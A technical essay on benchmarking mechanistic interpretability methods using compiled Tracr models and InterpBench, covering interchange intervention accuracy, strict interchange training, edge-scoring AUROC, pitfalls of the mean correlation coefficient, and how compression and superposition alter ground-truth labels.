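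More surprisingly, the candidate that scored −0.29 can also pass. It does so when {MLP 1, MLP 2} stands for `target_pos` and {Attn 1, Attn 2} for the sorted list. Attn 2 gets the target positions from MLP 1, so swapping the two MLP layers gives 3 2 1. Attn 2 also writes the final answer, so swapping the two attention layers gives the source's sorted list. Both results match the predictions, and the IIA is 100% for both variables, even though this grouping separates the two layers that compute `target_pos`.

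The error is visible only if we check the intermediate variable as well as the output. In the program, the sorted list comes after `target_pos`, so changing the list can't affect `target_pos`. But in the network, swapping {Attn 1, Attn 2} changes what MLP 1 reads, so `target_pos` takes the source's value. Pîslar and colleagues use an exact definition of abstraction that requires all the algorithm's variables to have the right values after an intervention, and this grouping doesn't meet it. IIA is easier to pass because it compares only the outputs.

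Testing `target_pos` by itself doesn't identify a single location either, because six different sets of components get an IIA of 100%. Attn 1 passes alone because MLP 1 recomputes the target positions from Attn 1's output. MLP 1 passes alone because Attn 2 reads MLP 1's output directly. Attn 1 and MLP 1 also pass together, and adding MLP 2 to any of these three sets doesn't change the result.

Gupta and colleagues add a second score, a strict version of IIA, which measures how often the output stays the same when we swap a component that the hypothesis assigns to no variable. If only MLP 1 is assigned to `target_pos`, swapping Attn 1 usually changes the output. If only Attn 1 is assigned to it, swapping MLP 1 usually does too. With Attn 2 assigned to the sorted list, only {Attn 1, MLP 1} passes both tests, with or without MLP 2. I think this is about as close to the correct grouping as interventions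 on the output can get, since they can't determine where an idle component belongs. But the strict score can't rule out the grouping by type, which assigns every component to a variable and so leaves none to swap.

A hypothesis can also get a high IIA because it specifies almost nothing about how the model computes its answer. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and tested several hypotheses about what each layer held. The hypothesis that a layer held everything needed for the finished sum got 100% at every layer, including early ones where the model had not yet added anything. Hypotheses about a partial sum, such as the first two numbers added together, were only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues call the first hypothesis trivial, and note that every extra piece of structure in an algorithm is another thing that could be wrong. For `sort_unique`,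 the equivalent is to put all four components in one group called "sorting", which passes every test without explaining how the model sorts.

### Scoring edges

Many methods look for the circuit before anyone groups its parts. Conmy and colleagues score these methods on how well they classify each edge as in the circuit or not. Leaving out the input, `sort_unique` has ten possible edges among its four components and the output. Three are in the circuit: Attn 1 to MLP 1, MLP 1 to Attn 2, and Attn 2 to the output.

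Most methods give each edge an importance score and keep the edges that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more of the true edges but also more of the false ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

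Suppose a method ranks the edges in this order: Attn 2 to output, MLP 1 to Attn 2, MLP 1 to output, Attn 1 to MLP 1, and then the rest. The third is false because the output doesn't depend on `target_pos` directly. The first two true edges each rank above all seven false ones, and the last ranks above six. The AUROC is (7 + 7 + 6)/21 ≈ 0.95.

This score doesn't measure grouping. A method could rank all ten edges perfectly without showing whether Attn 1 belongs with MLP 1 or is a separate step, which is the question that matters for coarse-graining. The score also evaluates the ranking rather than any particular circuit, so someone who wants a circuit still has to choose a threshold.

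AUROC can make a method look too good when true edges are rare, as they are in large models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, has 80,581 edges. If 3,500 of them belonged to the circuit, a method that found 90% of those and wrongly included only 5% of the others would have a very good point on its ROC curve. But it would return about 3,150 true edges and 3,850 false ones, so more than half of its circuit would be wrong.

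AUROC also needs a known circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore uses it only for a model trained to contain one. For ordinary language models, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculates how far the resulting curve is from perfect faithfulness. This usefully shows whether small circuits can reproduce the model's behaviour, but a circuit can do so without being the one the model's designer would recognise.

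### Scoring values

Other methods return numbers, such as one value per token that is supposed to track `target_pos`. For these, researchers often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compute the correlation between every true variable and every recovered one, match them one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and average the absolute correlations. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) gives the formula for $d$ variables as

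$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|C_{j,\pi(j)}\right|,$$

where $C_{j,k}$ is the correlation between true variable $j$ and recovered variable $k$, and $\pi$ runs over all the ways of matching them. The order, sign and scale of the recovered variables don't affect the score, which makes sense because a method has no way of knowing them.

A method can have a high MCC without having found anything the model computed. For example, when the input to `sort_unique` contains each number from 1 to $n$ once, such as 3 1 2, `target_pos` is the same as the token, so a method that returned the raw input would have a correlation of 1 with `target_pos`. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which uses MCC to evaluate a method for learning hidden variables, says that a high MCC means the true variables have been found, but this example shows that the claim is too strong.

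MCC can also give a correct answer a low score. Tracr stores `target_pos` as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each position. If a method finds exactly these dimensions, MCC matches the variable to only one of them, and a dimension that marks tokens belonging in the last position, for example, tracks the target position imperfectly. Each target position occurs once in a list of $n$ numbers, so the best correlation for a single dimension is $\sqrt{3/(n+1)}$. The score for the correct answer therefore falls as lists get longer, from 0.87 for three numbers to 0.71 for five and 0.5 for eleven.

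In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied these failures systematically. They built the "recovered" variables directly from the true ones, without training any networks, so they knew what score each deserved. When the true variables were strongly correlated with each other, MCC reached 0.97 even for recovered variables that each mixed all the true ones together. When nine out of ten variables were missing, MCC was still a perfect 1, because it averaged only over matched pairs. When each variable was spread over several dimensions, the score fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of dimensions grew, although no information was lost.

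Joshi and colleagues' most important result for interpretability work is that random numbers got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many recovered dimensions as samples. With so many candidates and so little data, some will match by luck. They consider MCC unreliable once the number of dimensions exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A researcher who tests 4,096 dimensions of a language model on a few hundred prompts far exceeds that ratio. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of random numbers next to the real one.

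It also helps to report the score of a deliberately scrambled answer. Saulus and colleagues randomly rotated the variables, which mixes them but keeps all their information, and still got an MCC of about 0.6 to 0.7. So on their simulated systems, a method that found the right information but failed to separate the variables would score close to 0.7.

### The right answer depends on the level of detail

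All of these scores compare a method's answer with a reference, and so far the reference has been the program as written. But `target_pos` comes from Tracr's two-step counting block, in which Attn 1 turns the number of smaller tokens, $w$, into $x = 1/(1+w)$ and MLP 1 recovers $w$. On the input 3 1 2:

| Token | 3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tokens, $w$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x$, from Attn 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
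| $1/x - 1$, from MLP 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| `target_pos`, counting from 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A method that puts Attn 1 and MLP 1 in separate groups, one for each step, describes the model correctly, but its ARI is 0, the same as chance. Putting everything in one group called "sorting" is also correct and also gets 0. The grouping given at the start is one of at least three correct answers, and it is the reference because Tracr treats `selector_width` as a single operation.

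The other scores do not reliably distinguish these levels. An intervention on Attn 1 alone passes the test for `target_pos`, as we saw. For lists of three numbers, the absolute correlation between $x$ and `target_pos` is 0.96, so the finer variable would get an almost perfect MCC score as a match for the coarser one.

The components can also be too coarse. Conmy and colleagues point out that before researchers search a network, they choose whether to divide it into heads and MLP layers, the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, or single neurons. In `sort_unique`, the edge from MLP 1 to Attn 2 is in the circuit. If we split Attn 2 into its three inputs, only the key input reads `target_pos`. The query input reads the positions and the value input reads the tokens. The split turns one true edge into one true edge and two false ones, so a method's AUROC can change even though the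 model and its algorithm stay the same.

*MIB* compares circuits at different levels by converting their sizes to a common measure. A component counts as all the edges that leave it, and one neuron out of a thousand counts as a thousandth of each of those edges. This conversion doesn't show which level gives the better explanation.

Joshi and colleagues argue that the data alone don't determine what counts as recovering the variables. Their example is an electrical circuit with a resistor, described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A method that reports all four is right, and so is one that reports only temperature and current. Which is better depends on what someone wants to do with the result.

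For a compiled model, the practical solution is to fix the level of detail before scoring and state it. An evaluator could also accept several references. For `sort_unique`, a fair evaluation would accept Attn 1 and MLP 1 as either one step or two, ignore where MLP 2 is placed, and reject any grouping that joins Attn 1 to Attn 2 but leaves out MLP 1. A method that merges everything would get credit for a true statement, but not for finding `target_pos`.

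Tracr's labels let the evaluator make the reference finer or coarser at will. Gupta and colleagues' trained models offer less choice, because training ties each step of the algorithm to whole attention heads and MLP layers. Training doesn't constrain how the network represents a variable inside those components. Gupta and colleagues leave finer divisions, such as particular directions within a head's output, to future work.

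## How can a network be trained to follow a known algorithm?

Tracr's models have a known algorithm, but their weights are very different from those that gradient descent produces. Gupta and colleagues wanted a known circuit and learned weights in the same model, so they made the swap used to test a causal abstraction part of training. This produced InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Its labels are reliable only to the extent that training made each model follow its intended circuit.

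### Training on swaps

The basic method is interchange intervention training (IIT), from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Its original purpose was to help a network generalise better by building in knowledge about the task.

With IIT, researchers choose a location in the network for a variable and train the network to put the variable there, instead of the usual approach of searching a trained network for it. Each training step makes one interchange intervention, on a variable $V$ of the algorithm and its chosen location $L$ in the network, and then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

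In the notation used earlier for IIA, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}=\sum_{a,a'}\ell\!\left(N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a),\;C^{V\leftarrow a'}(a)\right),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart two outputs are. IIA only counts how often they match, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The swapped values stay connected to the run that produced them, so a weight that comes before the swap can get two corrections, one from each run.

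The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that computes AND. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2-1$ is above zero. This happens only on the input (1, 1), so the network matches the algorithm on every input. Suppose we match $h_1$ to the algorithm's first input and $h_2$ to its second, then run both on the base input (0, 1) but replace the first variable with its value from the source input (1, 0). The algorithm now has two 1s and returns "true". The network has $h_1=0.45$ from the source and $h_2=0.5$ from the base, which gives −0.05, so it returns "false".

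Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the IIA is 81.25%. One training step on this swap raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changes the others. The same swap then gives about 0.13, and all 32 swaps succeed. Ordinary training would not have fixed this, because no input puts the network in the state that the swap creates.

Larger experiments show that a network can behave correctly without following the intended algorithm. A BERT model trained on extra examples labelled pairs of sentences perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was very low. With interchange intervention training (IIT), labelling accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% when the algorithm's variable was assigned to one of the later layers.

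Another experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test grids had digits in corners where they never appeared during training. Standard training got 99% on the training grids and 0% on the test grids, while IIT got 94% on the test grids. The IIT result depended on also swapping digits between different corners. Without those extra swaps, IIA was 99% on the training grids but 17% on the test grids, and almost every test answer was wrong. A network can therefore follow the chosen algorithm on its training inputs but not on others.

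### What the unassigned components do

IIT swaps only the components that the researcher has assigned to a variable, so its loss does not stop the other components from affecting the output.

Gupta and colleagues explain the problem with the function $3x+2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which should do any work. To see how this can go wrong, call that node $A$ and the other two $B$ and $C$, and let the network add up all three. Suppose training ends with $A=3x$, $B=x+1$ and $C=1-x$. With a base of $x=1$ and a source of $x=4$:

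| What we swap | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $A$ | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| $B$ | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The network is right on every input and passes every swap of $A$, so its IIT loss is zero. But $A$ does only part of the computation. The 2 comes from the other nodes, which also carry $x$ and cancel each other out. A benchmark with $A$ as its answer would therefore mark the correct finding that $B$ matters as a mistake.

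The paper that introduced IIT proves that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when the loss is zero. Looking back on the project, Gupta accepts the proof under the paper's own definition of causal abstraction, which covers only swaps of assigned components. The established definition that the paper cites also covers interventions on the other components, and these "leaky" networks don't satisfy it.

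Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for the unassigned components. Let $U$ be one of them and $y_a$ the correct output for the base input. Swapping $U$ should leave the answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}}=\sum_{a,a'}\ell\!\left(N^{U\leftarrow a'}(a),\;y_a\right).$$

A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's ordinary output $N(a)$ with $y_a$. It was already part of IIT and keeps the network from doing well on swaps but badly on normal inputs.

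In the $3x+2$ network, the strict loss penalises $B$ and $C$ for depending on $x$, but it doesn't force them to zero. The network could settle on $A=3x$, $B=1$ and $C=1$, which gives the right answer and passes both kinds of swap even though $B$ and $C$ supply the 2. Gupta and colleagues point out that unassigned components can contribute constants in this way. These components also need to be constant only on inputs like those used in training.

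Gupta's team also tried more direct fixes, such as freezing the weights outside the circuit or stopping gradients from reaching them, but none worked as well as the strict loss. Gupta suspects this is because the residual streams were so small. The unassigned components started with random weights and added noise to the dimensions that the circuit needed, whereas the strict loss made some of their outputs much smaller.

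### Building InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues released 17 models in 2024, 16 from RASP programs and one for a language task. They later added 69 more from RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the 85 programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench.

For each program, the algorithm is the compiled Tracr model, and the variables are its attention heads and MLP layers. This sets the level of detail at which the trained network has to match the algorithm. For example, if a program uses Tracr's counting block, the network has to carry out the block's two steps in separate components.

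The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads are unused. Each Tracr head is assigned to a random head in the same layer of the new network, so a circuit-finding method can't score well by always choosing the first head. Each Tracr MLP layer is assigned to the MLP layer at the same depth. Each head in the new network has half the internal dimension of its Tracr counterpart, so the network can't simply copy Tracr's layout.

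The model for `frac_prevs`, the program that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", has two layers with four heads each. Only one MLP layer and one head should do any work, out of ten components in total. With "xacx" as the base and "aaxa" as the source, the three losses have these targets:

| Loss | What training swaps | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | The MLP layer assigned to `is_x` | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 |
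| Strict | An unassigned head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Behaviour | Nothing | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Gupta and colleagues trained each of the original models on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs until it scored 100% for both IIA and strict IIA on a separate validation set. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. The resulting weight distributions resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than Tracr's do.

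Training is somewhat sensitive to the random seed and to the weight given to the strict loss. In a test on seven tasks, scores after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) had an average standard deviation of 7 to 9 percentage points across seeds. When the loss weight was too low, unassigned components affected the output, and when it was too high, the assigned components followed the algorithm less closely.

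### A circuit for indirect objects

The language task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Rousell's compiled circuit also performs. Gupta and colleagues turned a simplified version of the circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small into a three-step algorithm. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works as follows:

1. The duplicate token head looks for repeated tokens. At the second "John", it outputs the position of the first "John", which is 4. For a token with no earlier copy, it outputs −1.
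2. The S-inhibition head takes that position and picks up the token there, "John". The S stands for the subject of the sentence, the person who should not be the answer.
3. The name mover head raises the scores of all the names in the prompt except the inhibited one, which leaves "Mary".

The word "to" also occurs twice in this prompt, but it isn't a name, so the last step ignores it.

The algorithm does not have to be written in RASP. The researchers wrote one directly and trained a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer to follow it. They applied the IIT and strict losses only at the last token, where the model has to produce the name, and trained the model on ordinary next-token prediction everywhere else. They also assigned each step to a whole layer, so the known answer for this model gives the layer that performs each step but not which of its heads do.

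In the trained model, swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer in 48% to 100% of cases, while swapping one outside it did so in at most 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 prompts and found a much less clear separation, with some components outside the published circuit having larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the original researchers hadn't studied that layer, so it isn't clearly labeled as inside or outside the circuit. This is a good reason to use a model whose circuit was chosen in advance. However, the separation is clean in the trained model because it lacks much of what makes the real circuit difficult, including the several heads that share a single step in GPT-2.

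### Checking the unassigned components

Gupta and colleagues trained models on the original 16 RASP tasks with and without the strict loss, then swapped each component in turn. Without the strict loss, several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output, so plain IIT had not produced the intended circuits. With the strict loss, these effects rounded to zero in 12 of the 16 models, and the largest was 9%, in the model for `frac_prevs`.

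Passing this check is not very surprising, since the training penalised swaps. Replacing a component with its average output is a more independent test, and the models passed it too, with the same maximum of 9%.

They did not pass when the components were replaced with zeros. One model computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Zeroing a typical unassigned component changed 75% of its answers, and zeroing the one with the largest effect changed all of them. In a model that detects spam, zeroing the circuit's own component changed none of the answers, but zeroing one unassigned component changed 10% of them.

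Constant contributions could explain much of this. In the $3x+2$ network with $B=1$ and $C=1$, swapping $B$ or replacing it with its average has no effect, but setting it to zero changes the answer for $x=1$ from 5 to 4. Gupta and colleagues say that the failure may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they add that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

Whether this matters depends on what the label means. If it means that only the circuit's components carry information from the input to the output, constants elsewhere don't make it wrong, because they act like a bias term. But the label is wrong for several of these models if it means that everything else could be deleted.

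However, the weaker claim also runs into trouble when all the unassigned components are ablated together. A component with a constant output is equal to its own average, so mean ablation should leave such a model intact. For some tasks it doesn't:

| Task | Largest effect of averaging one unassigned component | Accuracy with all of them averaged | Accuracy with all of them zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
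| `frac_prevs` | 9% | 0% | 13% |
| Opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| Copy the input unchanged | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Remove repeated neighbours | 0% | 83% | 53% |
| Detect spam | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classify emojis by sentiment | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the copying model, swapping, averaging or zeroing any single unassigned component has an effect of no more than about 1%, but averaging all of them at once costs the model more than a third of its accuracy. Either many small effects add up, or the other components compensate when only one is changed.

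The result for `frac_prevs` looks worse than it is because the test counts an answer as wrong if it moves by 0.05 or more. Accuracy is 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a large tolerance for fractions between 0 and 1, equal to the difference between a half and three quarters.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once pushes the network into states it never normally reaches, and they expect ordinary models to have the same problem. This is plausible, but it can only happen if later components still use the outputs of components that are supposed to be irrelevant.

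The labelled circuit for `frac_prevs` fails the standard faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. A method that searches for a faithful circuit using mean ablation could reasonably include some components outside the labelled circuit, and the benchmark would count each of them as an error. I would treat the labels as a reliable record of what happens when components are swapped one at a time on inputs like the training data, and be more careful with methods that ablate many components together.

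### Closing the backup route

The strict loss may itself encourage components to compensate for one another. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso raised this possibility in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), a project mainly about training several circuits to share one MLP layer. The original training swaps only one unassigned component at a time, so all the others work normally. Suppose two spare heads do the same job as the head in the circuit. A later MLP layer could compare the three heads and ignore the output of whichever spare head has been swapped. The spare heads would then help the model during training without being penalised for it. This is a guess, and they did not show that any model had learned it, but it would fit the drop in the copying model.

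Their fix is to include each unassigned component in the swap with a probability of 50%. With two unassigned heads, training swaps both 25% of the time, only one 50% of the time, and neither 25% of the time, so the model can no longer depend on an unassigned head being available.

They also simplified the optimisation. The original training updates the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, because a single update on the combined loss had worked less well. Anders found that the combined loss works if the optimiser discounts earlier gradients faster.

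Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models. Many of these score slightly below 100% on the swap tests, but all score above 99.6%.

### The attempt to add more models

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise circuits from labelled examples. InterpBench had too few distinct examples, so they applied SIIT to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench. They then reloaded each trained transformer from its saved weights and checked whether it still gave the program's outputs on new inputs. Twenty-one candidates failed this check and one did not compile within the time limit, which left eight.

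The check covers only ordinary behaviour, so these 21 models could be ruled out without examining their circuits. The failure rate may not be typical of SIIT, because InterpBench already contained 59 programs from TracrBench and the remaining ones may well be harder to train. Some of the failed models might have passed with more computing time or different settings.

Still, a benchmark that includes only the programs that train successfully will tend to contain easy ones. Five of the eight models that Tan and colleagues kept have circuits with at most three edges, counting the link between a component's input and its output as an edge. Three edges are about enough for one MLP layer between the input and the output, with no intermediate variable for a grouping method to find.

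InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues found that one released model was defective and 48 more each had the same circuit as one of eight others. Many of the tasks apply a function such as a square, a cube or a cosine to each number separately, and Tracr can compile any of these into a lookup table in a single MLP layer. Tan and colleagues also count 84 models from RASP programs and two for IOI, rather than 85 and one. The program for removing repeated neighbours appears twice in the published task lists, which may account for part of the difference.

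Gupta writes that the method took far too long to get working even on Tracr programs and that it doesn't scale. One reason is the number of possible swaps. The `frac_prevs` model has eight unassigned components, which can be swapped in 255 combinations, and each additional component roughly doubles that number. Sampling combinations at random keeps training feasible, but it leaves most of them untested in a large model.

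## What happens to the variables when the network is compressed?

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, so a change to one variable doesn't disturb the others. But trained networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, in directions that are not at right angles. The usual name for this is *superposition*, and the standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which notes that the overlap makes it impossible to describe a network's activations in terms of pure features.

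Suppose a network stores three variables, A, B and C, in only two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers read a variable by projecting the stored vector onto its direction. If A is 1 and the others are 0, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, then gives the right values for all three. But if A and B are both 1, their readings are each 1/2 instead of 1. Grouping variables this way therefore works only if they are rarely active together.

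It also complicates interventions. Changing A from 1 to 0 moves the readings of B and C by 1/2 each, so a swap meant to test one variable also changes the other two.

### Squeezing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues produced this kind of overlap on purpose by compressing Tracr's models. They froze all the weights of the compiled model and trained one new matrix, $W$, which maps the original $D$ dimensions of the residual stream to a smaller number $d$. Every layer writes to the stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose $W^\top$. If a layer of the original model would have read the vector $x$, its counterpart reads

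$$x\,W W^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ measure how strongly each original dimension survives, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much one dimension leaks into another.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\text{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}=\sum_i\big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the compiled model's output, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed model. The first loss preserves the answers. The second is there to preserve the algorithm, by penalising any layer whose output differs from the original. Lindner's team could have used a separate matrix for each layer, or let the other weights change as well. That might have produced more realistic models, but with less assurance that they still ran the program.

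The `frac_prevs` model, which tracks the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", has 14 dimensions. It worked essentially as well when compressed to 6 dimensions and got worse below that.

The team examined a version compressed to 8 dimensions. The variables the program needs (the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own directions. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, since the program only needs to know whether a token is an "x". The position codes overlapped, which does little harm because each token has exactly one position, so two codes are never active at the same token.

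Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to reduce dimensions, gave a different result. PCA keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. If all four letters are equally common, the dimension for "a" varies as much as the one for "x", so PCA does not favor the one that matters. `frac_prevs` varies less than either because it is an average over several tokens. A grouping method that first kept the top principal components could therefore lose `frac_prevs`, the program's output variable, and keep letters the program does not use.

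The learned compression caused one overlap that toy models of superposition had not shown. The input dimension for "x" and the variable `is_x` carry nearly the same information, and their directions partly coincide. Copying a token's input dimensions from another run after the first MLP layer changes nothing in the plain compiled model, but in the compressed model it shifts what the attention head reads as `is_x`. An evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the head reads the token itself.

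### A variable that changed its code

Lindner and colleagues also compressed `sort_unique`, the program that sorts a list by computing each token's target position. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers did not produce the same outputs as the original's. The cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed at about 0.8.

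They traced the difference to `target_pos`. Tracr stores this variable as a one-hot vector, whereas the compressed model seemed to store it as a number in a single dimension. For the input 3 1 2, the two codes would look like this:

| Token | 3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Numerical code | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The layer-matching loss penalises exactly this kind of change, and it happened anyway.

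The evidence for the new code is the pattern of layer outputs, and the attention heads probably rely on more than a single number. For a given output position, a head scores each token with a linear function of the stream at that token. A linear function of one number is always highest at the smallest or largest value, so a head that had only the target position as a number could find the tokens that belong first and last in the sorted list, but not the one in the middle. Some other part of the stream must also contribute, and interchange interventions on the new dimension would show how much that dimension contributes.

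At the level of the program, the algorithm apparently survived compression. The model still works out target positions and uses them to move the tokens. The frozen layers also kept their roles, so the correct grouping of components is the same as before. However, the compiler's list of which dimension means what no longer holds. An evaluator who trusted the old labels would look for `target_pos` in the wrong form, and would mark a method as mistaken for correctly describing the new form.

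The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) would even go up. For lists of five numbers, it would rise from at most 0.71 for the one-hot code to 1 for a purely numerical code.

Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for building compression into the compiler, but also an opportunity to learn how networks tend to represent things. They suggest rotating the residual stream if the aim is only to stop interpretability tools from reading variables directly from the axes. The evaluator can apply the same rotation to the labels, so the ground truth stays exact. But a rotation preserves right angles, so it creates no overlap between variables.

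The same doubt about labels arises when researchers put a program's variables into a much larger network. *Tracr-Injection* fine-tunes GPT-2 Large so that a linear projection of its residual stream matches the residual stream of a compiled model. At the last matched layer, training also replaces everything outside the projected subspace with values from another input, which pushes the model to rely on the program's variables. The model scored 99.9% on a bracket-matching task, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Adding noise to the subspace did much more damage than adding it to random directions, so the model appears to use the injected variables.

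Results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed. For sequences three times as long, bracket matching still reached 98.5%, compared with 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Counting fell to 2.8%, and addition of four-digit numbers to 0.9%. The compiled program isn't expected to handle every unfamiliar case, but the paper concludes that the model stops representing the same variables on inputs far from the training data, so its labels are good evidence only near that data.

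### Several circuits in one layer

Compression makes variables share dimensions, but each layer of a compressed Tracr model still performs only the operations the compiler assigned to it. In trained networks, components may also serve several functions. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses the term circuit superposition for subnetworks that share parameters. It argues that real circuits are very unlikely to keep their parameters separate, because that would limit how many circuits could fit in a network.

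Coarse-graining is harder when circuits share components. Suppose head 1 belongs to one circuit, head 2 to another, and both circuits use the same MLP layer. A method that puts every component in exactly one group must either leave the MLP layer out of one circuit or merge the two circuits. The adjusted Rand index can't be used to score the correct answer, which puts the MLP layer in both groups, because it only compares groupings in which each component belongs to one group.

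Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers with this property, using strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). They began with four small tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left brackets than right ones, removing repeated neighbours, and removing any letter that has appeared before. They wrote an algorithm for each task by hand and trained a separate transformer to follow it, to check that a transformer could. They then trained one network to follow several of the algorithms, with circuits that overlap in the MLP layers but not in the attention heads. The first token of each input specifies the task, and a spare head reads it.

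Swaps between tasks can give an algorithm tokens it has no rule for. For example, if training copies the task token from a bracket input into a letter input, the bracket algorithm receives letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones.

They measured ordinary accuracy and accuracy under SIIT's swaps, on 2,000 validation inputs for each circuit in a model. These measures concern whole heads and MLP layers, so they don't show what happens inside the shared MLP, which was the point of the project. They hoped its neurons would become polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do. Anders did not have time to check whether this happened. The network could instead have given each task its own neurons. The circuits would then share a layer but no neurons, and a method that works on neurons could separate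 them easily.

The design favours sharing neurons between circuits, because each input involves only one task and the circuits never use the layer at the same time. But there would be little pressure to reuse neurons in a layer that has plenty of them.

Anders had also planned to train sparse autoencoders on these models, but foresaw that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, the reason would be unclear. The autoencoder could be at fault, or training might never have given the models the intended structure. Someone would have to examine the neurons first to tell which.

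### Can sparse autoencoders undo the sharing?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a model stores its variables in overlapping directions, the dictionary should ideally contain those directions.

The closest thing to a direct test on compressed Tracr models comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They compressed a program that reverses a list and one that sorts it, using a method like Lindner's with an added ReLU to suppress small amounts of interference. They then trained SAEs on the last layer's activations and computed the number of effective features,

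$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Superposition, on this definition, means that $F$ is larger than the number of dimensions.

The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model has about 10 effective features. Transformers that the team trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features. The models kept working as compression reduced their dimensions to the number of effective features. Compressing them further made them lose features and eventually fail, so they never reached superposition in this sense.

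Bereska and colleagues think the reason is that these algorithms use most of their variables on every input, whereas superposition needs variables that are usually inactive. This need not conflict with the overlapping position codes in `frac_prevs`, since some directions can overlap even when the total number of features doesn't exceed the number of dimensions. It suggests that compressing small sorting and reversal programs is a poor way to imitate the superposition in a language model. The team had expected to get models with a range of superposition levels. The experiment also counts features without matching them to the program's variables, so it doesn't show whether an SAE would find `target_pos`.

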